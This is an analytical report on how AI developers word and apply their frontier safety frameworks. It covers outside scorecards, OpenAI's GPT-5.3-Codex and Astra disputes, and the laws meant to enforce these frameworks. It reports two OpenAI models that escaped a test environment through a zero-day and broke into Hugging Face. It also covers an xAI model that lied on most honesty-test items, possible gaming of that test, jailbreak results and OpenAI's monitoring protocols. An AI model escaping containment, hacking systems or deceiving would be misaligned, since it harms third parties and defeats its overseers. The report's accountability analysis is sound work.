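Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given such evaluators an employee's full access, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. The limited access matters because these evaluators could verify any later joint pause. They would also need some power over the companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testing can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty to fix the problems testers find.

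On 30 November, Amodei announced several more steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Besides delaying its next model, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. None of these steps depends on what competitors do, though Parekh notes that Amodei described them as experiments.

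In one of these steps, Anthropic commits on its own to a 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic were only six model generations away from losing control, the 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days in total. He objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will too.

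The 14-day promise may also implicitly depend on competitors, because "the frontier" could mean the best model Anthropic has built or the best anyone has built. Under the second reading, a new Anthropic model slightly weaker than a rival's best would need no waiting period.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is a sacrifice or a missed deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic, quotes a critic who accused the company of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. The same piece reports that Anthropic had already described the delay as a security measure in its share prospectus in late October. The company therefore probably didn't invent that explanation for the November essay, but the prospectus doesn't show what caused the delay.

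Companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more powerful models on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

It is unclear whether Anthropic would want a joint pause even if everyone else agreed to one. Amodei wrote in November that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. That promise has no exception for competitors, but it depends entirely on what the company believes. Zvi has asked Amodei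 whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant party. If he wouldn't, the values in the two-developer example don't describe Anthropic, and a shared date and a reliable verifier would not be enough to make it pause.

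## How vague are the frameworks when outsiders score them?

Three groups have scored the companies' safety commitments item by item, whereas critics of a framework usually argue from a handful of clauses. All three groups complained about vague wording or thresholds that nobody could measure, but they also scored many other things, so a company's overall score doesn't reliably show how vague its text is.

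### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and scored the text of each framework on every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

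Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33, followed by G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, with 24. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision any company had on each of the 65 criteria.

| Dimension | Median | Best provisions combined | Highest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
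| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Anthropic, 49% |

The governance scores weaken some companies' argument that their commitments are vague because the science is immature. A company can name a risk officer or hire an internal auditor without waiting for better tests, yet the median score for governance is barely higher than the median for analysing risks. However, many of the low governance scores reflect missing clauses rather than vague ones. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven did for internal audit.

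Meta lost points for vagueness on a criterion that covers whether a framework describes, in words, how good its safeguards against misuse have to be. Meta scored 10 percent because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". Anthropic scored 50 percent. It required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help towards a catastrophe beyond what other tools offered, but it set no equivalent standard for more dangerous models. OpenAI scored 75 percent for separating three aims: resisting attempts to bypass the safeguards, detecting harmful use, and limiting access to vetted users.

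None of these descriptions contains a number. A companion criterion requires one, such as a limit of 1 percent on successful bypass attempts, and no company scored above 10 percent on it. That score is hard to reconcile with xAI's August 2025 framework, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. The researchers may have counted that limit under a different criterion.

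Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will" but higher than saying nothing. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of the discretionary phrasing that lowered the company's score. The same statement still scored 50 percent on the criterion about checking that safeguards keep working, because most companies had written even less.

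### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what companies had done rather than what they had written. They covered the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024, counting only evidence the company had published itself.

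The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average, from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The promise to protect model weights was also a poor fit for some signatories, since they mostly don't develop models.

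The researchers had to fill in missing detail before they could score the companies. In one commitment, companies promised in general terms to strengthen their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, improve privacy and protect children. The researchers split this into four questions, one for each activity. The commitment did not specify how much of each activity was enough, so the researchers wrote more specific criteria and refined them when scorers disagreed.

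A vague clause loses points in the assessment of frameworks, but it could earn full marks in the White House study, where the researchers first settled what the clause required and then scored the company's conduct. A vague promise might even be easier to score well on, since showing that it "advances" safety research takes a company much less work than meeting a fixed target.

The researchers also found that the commitments' scope changed between the two rounds of signing. The July 2023 promises covered models beyond the industry's frontier, while those made in September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company two years behind the leaders might never build a model that fell under the July wording, but the September wording would apply to every improved model it built.

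Wang and colleagues made three recommendations. Commitments should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should be written for particular companies, or for companies that do the same kind of work, so that a company without model weights doesn't promise to protect them. And they should let the public check the results, for example by requiring each company to report after six months on what it did for each commitment. Ideally, companies would also report what they changed because of the pledge, which the researchers could not tell from public information.

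### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D−s, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

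Anthropic got a B− and OpenAI a C+ for safety frameworks, one of the six areas. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

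The reviewers were harsher about changes to the texts. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own near a danger threshold, in some cases by making the promises depend on what competitors do. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They were criticizing weaker promises as much as vaguer ones. A company that deletes a promise to pause makes its framework less demanding, but the remaining text may still be clear.

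Five companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as those on safeguards that a customer could remove, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

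### What a low mark can mean

A framework can lose points because a clause is vague, a clause is missing, or a criterion requires something no AI company does yet. The table gives examples of each from the assessment of the twelve frameworks.

| What the criterion asked for | What the framework contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how good safeguards against misuse must be | Meta: risk reduced to "moderate levels" | 10% |
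| A maximum acceptable risk that combines severity and probability | OpenAI: severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve: no such promise | 0% |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | OpenAI: will "halt further development" at the Critical level | 50% |
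| The same commitment to halt | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 50% |

Meta and OpenAI both got 10 percent in the first two rows, although Meta's wording is vague and OpenAI's is fairly exact. OpenAI lost points because it gave no probability. Nuclear regulators can ask for a probability because they have decades of operating records, which AI developers lack. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational for this reason, but defend it by arguing that investors and officials may expect frameworks to provide the same assurance as risk management in other dangerous industries.

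The wordings in the last two rows differ but got the same mark. xAI's "may" leaves the company free to do nothing. OpenAI's commitment is firmer, but it lost points for not covering models the company had already released.

The overall scores do not seem to measure mainly vagueness, since companies that use many numbers can still score poorly. METR singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, yet they scored 16 and 11 percent, both below the median. xAI scored only 5 percent for safeguards and monitoring, partly because it gave no details of its security measures.

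The index's grades are also an unreliable measure of how well a framework is written. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, but each got a D− for safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which did have a framework, got only a slightly higher grade, a D.

### Who did the scoring, and when

Vague wording also makes the scores less reliable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, particularly when its language is ambiguous. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often people working separately would have agreed. The team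 published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can find where they disagree.

Small disagreements over scoring could change which company ranks first. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them from 25 to 50 percent would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would close the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking also depends on the weight given to governance. Without that dimension, OpenAI would lead by about 33 percent to 29.

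Agreement among reviewers is harder to judge in the index because the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Two Cs produce the same average as an A and an F. Reviewers could also decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area.

Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could write excellent safety rules and still oppose that ban. Strict reviewers would mark every company down, which probably affects the grades more than the ranking, so the ranking is likely more reliable than the claim that three companies failed.

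SaferAI disclosed a more specific conflict of interest, as it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's section on frameworks, but left the grading to its own reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on frameworks in both SaferAI's ranking and the index, but because of this overlap, the matching results are weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

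Several of the scored texts are also out of date. The SaferAI researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and gave it 100 percent for specifying how often the company would test its models. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and says it can't describe its tests in much detail in advance. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still appears to be its latest, so the scores of 34 and 33 percent now compare a superseded text with a current one. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The index is more recent, but its evidence predates Anthropic's version 3.4 and everything the companies announced that autumn.

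### Measuring vagueness separately

None of the three studies measures vagueness on its own. The assessment of frameworks comes closest, because some of its criteria are paired, with one scoring whether a company states a standard in words and the other whether it gives a number. On the safeguards criteria, OpenAI scored 75 percent for standards in words and at most 10 percent for numbers, which suggests that it has described its aims well without saying how much success is enough.

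Researchers could count qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "may" quickly, and the count would be easy to repeat. But long documents would score worse unless researchers adjusted for length. They would also be giving every qualifier the same weight, even though one "may" in the clause on pausing matters more than twenty uses of "appropriate" in a description of staff training.

A better test would be whether readers agree on what a clause requires. Suppose 20 people read a promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that its filters block at least 99 of 100 listed requests. They then learn that the laboratory counted 97 and the company released the model anyway. All 20 should call this a breach. Another 20 people get the same facts, but their promise requires only "adequate safeguards". If 11 see a breach and 9 don't, two randomly chosen readers from this group would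 agree about 48 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in the first group. Since the facts are the same, the difference must come from the wording or from chance, and larger groups would make chance a less likely explanation.

Agreement among readers would not by itself show that a promise restricts a company much. Readers would probably also agree that releasing this model didn't break a promise that "we aim to release our models responsibly". The researchers would therefore need to test each clause on several cases, from a company with excellent safeguards to one with none. If readers agree every time that the company kept the promise, the clause is clear but forbids nothing.

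## What happened when the wording was disputed?

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about whether OpenAI had just broken a clause of its Preparedness Framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project said OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for such a model, and OpenAI said it hadn't. The dispute was over whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the next column.

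### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, on 5 February. The company wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any previous launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed all three tests OpenAI uses as warning signs. In one, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. Sam Altman was less guarded and called it the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

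A table in OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards required at each capability level. For a model with High cyber capability, these include protections against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model itself from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI must have them for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

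Late in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that High cyber capability always triggered the misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

| What OpenAI knows about a model it uses widely in-house | Must it have the safeguards? Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
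|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, with long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| High cyber capability, without long-range autonomy | Yes | No |
| High cyber capability, autonomy uncertain | Yes | Depends on how OpenAI treats the doubt |

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Calvin. OpenAI replied that it was "confident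 in our compliance".

The clause can be read either way, but the critics' reading is more natural. OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The heading of the safeguards column describes them as "risk-specific", which suggests that each one responds to a risk in the column beside it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response to a model that has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But the drafters did put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and included none about autonomy.

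OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on something it couldn't measure well. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, such as the public benchmark TerminalBench. The other evidence in the card was mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a test by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, though those rankings only compare that model with others and don't show whether it could run an entire attack alone.

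OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also couldn't measure autonomy reliably, but it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, even its own reading would have required the safeguards. OpenAI could fairly reply that the model had passed every hacking test meant to serve as a warning, whereas the proxies for autonomy and its own experts' judgment suggested that the model lacked autonomy.

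The two readings may also have differed less in practice than they appear to. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument under the critics' reading, but it would have had to set it out in a formal report for its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it acknowledged that this monitoring took place after the fact and would not be adequate for such a report.

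The problems were an ambiguous clause and a missing test, and OpenAI made both worse by explaining the clause only when it released the model. In practice, OpenAI also decided what the clause meant. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Gallagher notes that no independent body could resolve such a dispute before a release. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

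### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. Nolan (2026) reported that several safety experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

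The breach also reopened the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI was required to have the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the commitment, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. But OpenAI had promised those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and the models broke out during a test. It is also unclear whether a test counts as deployment, a question nobody needed to resolve in February.

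A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and developing, without human intervention, "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It can also reach that level by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

"Of all severity levels" could mean that a model must produce exploits at every level, including the most severe, or that exploits of any severity count. A model that finds 40 moderate flaws in well-defended systems, but never one that gives an attacker full control of a machine, is Critical only under the second reading. Johnston thought the July models were Critical on a plain reading, but he accepted that the threshold might require a worse kind of flaw, such as one in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

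"Many", "hardened" and "critical" are vague too. The models had broken out of OpenAI's own test environment and into one other company, Hugging Face, which may not count as many systems. People could also disagree about whether a site that hosts AI models is critical. The critics have a better argument under the second route, which doesn't mention severity or require many targets. OpenAI could still have answered that the attack wasn't novel or that Hugging Face wasn't hardened.

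OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical, but said it would publish a technical report after a review. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It didn't describe the unreleased model or explain how the threshold applied to the breach. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had deactivated that model.

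### Astra and the promise to halt

The first model OpenAI labeled Critical was Astra (released as GPT-6 Astra), which had no part in the breach.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level | Paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggests that Astra may be Critical | Continued some Astra training and testing under the new controls, and kept much other Astra work paused |
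| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Required stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| 3 September | No change | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company held back its largest training run. By 18 August, it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

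It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, because the promise applied only until the company had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it doesn't appear to have done so before Astra reached that level.

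OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards elsewhere. In its 18 August statement, it described how it was isolating the computers that run code written by models and cutting riskier work off from the internet. It was also monitoring all use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

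These measures are substantial, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to put them in the framework or have an outsider approve them. But OpenAI didn't call them a Critical standard in either August statement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were enough to end the duty to halt. If the measures were enough, OpenAI was free to continue, and its pauses went beyond what it had promised. The training that continued in August broke the promise if Astra was already Critical and the measures fell short.

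OpenAI might also say that the duty hadn't begun, since it designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September. That would be a stricter test than it used for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High because it couldn't rule that level out. It designated Astra as Critical 25 days after saying it couldn't rule that level out, although it applied its strictest security controls in the meantime. The framework partly covers this situation by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but the instruction to halt is tied to the threshold itself.

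The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it decides that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so releasing Astra did not in itself break the framework. The company restricted Astra's most powerful hacking functions. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

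The designation didn't settle what "of all severity levels" means. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) opens with a summary of the threshold that leaves out severity. It says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may have seen Astra exploit flaws at every level, or it may have decided that the phrase doesn't require this. Because OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating at this level, it evidently had not given that rating to either model from the July breach. OpenAI itself decided both the dispute over those models, which came from ambiguous and vague wording, and the dispute over the halt, which came from a safeguards standard it had promised but not written.

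### Disputes at xAI, Google and Anthropic

Gallagher describes disputes at three other developers. Her account comes from the organisation that made the complaints, so it is mainly one side's version.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an exact rule. xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model that carries out tasks on its own may be more likely to escape control, not less. The number was perfectly clear, so the two sides could disagree only about which models the rule covered, and xAI decided that by releasing the model.

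A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest to comply, which is the purpose of such a rule, or it may have trained the model to do well on that particular test. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. "Material" is vague, but a score that more than doubles is hard to call borderline, even allowing for the extra reasoning time.

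When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and didn't dispute the wording. The spokesperson later added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If it was right, the main problem was missing information rather than vague wording, since outsiders couldn't tell which model Google had evaluated or check its answer.

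The complaint about Anthropic concerns the separate Frontier Compliance Framework it published shortly before California's law took effect, to satisfy that law. By doing this, Anthropic chose which of its promises would have legal force. Gallagher writes that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

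OpenAI published its own document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI described it as applying the relevant parts of its existing approach. A similar dispute might therefore begin with an argument about which document OpenAI had to follow.

### Which disputes become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies break their promises, because most became public after a company published something that critics could use. OpenAI pointed out the ambiguity in its own system card, and xAI's critics needed both a published limit and a published score. A company that reports its test results in detail gives watchdogs more evidence than one that publishes little, and a company without a framework can't be accused of breaking it. Counting accusations could therefore make the more open companies look worse.

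Disputes inside a company are harder to see. If a safety team argues that a model has crossed a threshold, the public usually won't hear about it, whether the team loses the argument or wins and delays the launch. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent those in which a company interpreted its own wording strictly, although OpenAI did announce its August pauses.

Vague promises may also produce fewer public disputes than precise or ambiguous ones, because critics have less to point to. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards against misuse "sufficiently" minimised the risk. It had paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to give forbidden answers. The testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer of the safeguards and found 6 complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed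 another in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on roughly 78 percent of the forbidden requests in a test set, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request.

OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because it thought new jailbreaks would be hard to find and its monitoring could still catch people who used them. That conclusion is debatable given those results, but the complaint Nolan reported in February was about the autonomy condition. A critic who thought ten hours was too little protection could not have cited a broken promise, because OpenAI had never said how long its safeguards should hold out.

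## Can the law hold a company to a vague promise?

California's attorney general would have difficulty enforcing a vague promise. Since January 2026, a state law has allowed the attorney general to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework. If the framework doesn't specify how long safeguards should hold out, a court can't easily find that they failed too soon. Laws against misleading consumers and investors have a similar limit, since they mostly apply to statements definite enough to be false.

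### What California's law enforces

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on large developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million the year before. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum for any of these subjects, so a company that defines its threshold as "a significant increase in risk" has still described a threshold.

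A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a banned misleading statement. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that releases one model without three promised safeguards has committed one violation or three.

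SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks either. Legislators amended the bill so that neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The exception doesn't excuse a company for breaking its framework. Suppose a company's filters block 97 of 100 listed requests for weapons information, but the company makes a reasonable counting error and thinks they block 99. It releases the model and announces that it followed its framework. Whether it has broken the law depends on what the framework promised.

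| What the framework promised | Did the company break its framework? | Did it make a banned statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our filters will block at least 99 of the 100 requests." | Yes | No, because the error was honest and reasonable |
| "We will have adequate safeguards." | Only if a court decides that 97 is inadequate | No, for the same reason |
| "We will have safeguards that we judge sufficient." | No | No, because the announcement was true |

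With the third wording, the company has in effect written a good-faith exception into its duty to comply. This exception is broader than the legislature's because the company's judgment has to be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable.

The attorney general would at least have better evidence than a watchdog group. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks and report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. Such an employee might know that managers privately thought the safeguards were weak, which is the evidence needed against a company that promised only to use its own judgment.

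Ambiguous wording is a separate problem, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. It does require courts to interpret the law itself liberally to serve its purposes, which the attorney general could cite to argue for a stricter reading of a framework. The company could answer that it shouldn't pay a penalty for breaking a duty it never clearly accepted.

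Some duties in SB 53 don't depend on how a company words its framework. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### New York's version

Amendments in March 2026 made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resemble SB 53. The act bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends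 the RAISE Act*. The state attorney general enforces the act, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that private citizens can't sue under it.

Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives a new state office the power to make rules. If that power extends to the contents of frameworks, the office could require companies to define terms that they now leave open. This difference could matter more for vague wording than the higher penalty for repeat violations.

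### Promises that mislead consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sometimes act on a promise that no statute makes binding. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy, deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

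This is easier to show when the claim is specific. In 2020, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock its customers' meetings. Engineers can check who holds the keys. The hotel group Wyndham had made a vaguer promise, to use "commercially reasonable" efforts to protect its guests' data. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging among other things that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text. Wyndham settled in 2015, so no court made a final ruling on what the phrase required. The case suggests that the FTC can pursue a vague promise when a company's conduct falls far below any plausible reading of it, though a borderline case would be much harder.

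The Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 contains both specific and vague promises. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. It would have an easy case against a company that never designated the promised board committee. The promise of "robust" controls is more like Wyndham's promise of "reasonable" efforts. The Cato Institute asks whether a good report from an auditor would protect a company from legal action. The pledge leaves that open, though a good report would presumably help the company argue that it hadn't misled anyone.

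The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. The text provides some weak evidence that it did, because the companies described their aim as developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in The Western Journal. A bank that connects a model to its own computers probably cares whether the developer can stop the model from hacking, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the pledge. A deception claim depends on what customers reasonably understood, so President Trump's description of the agreement as "morally" binding wouldn't necessarily defeat one.

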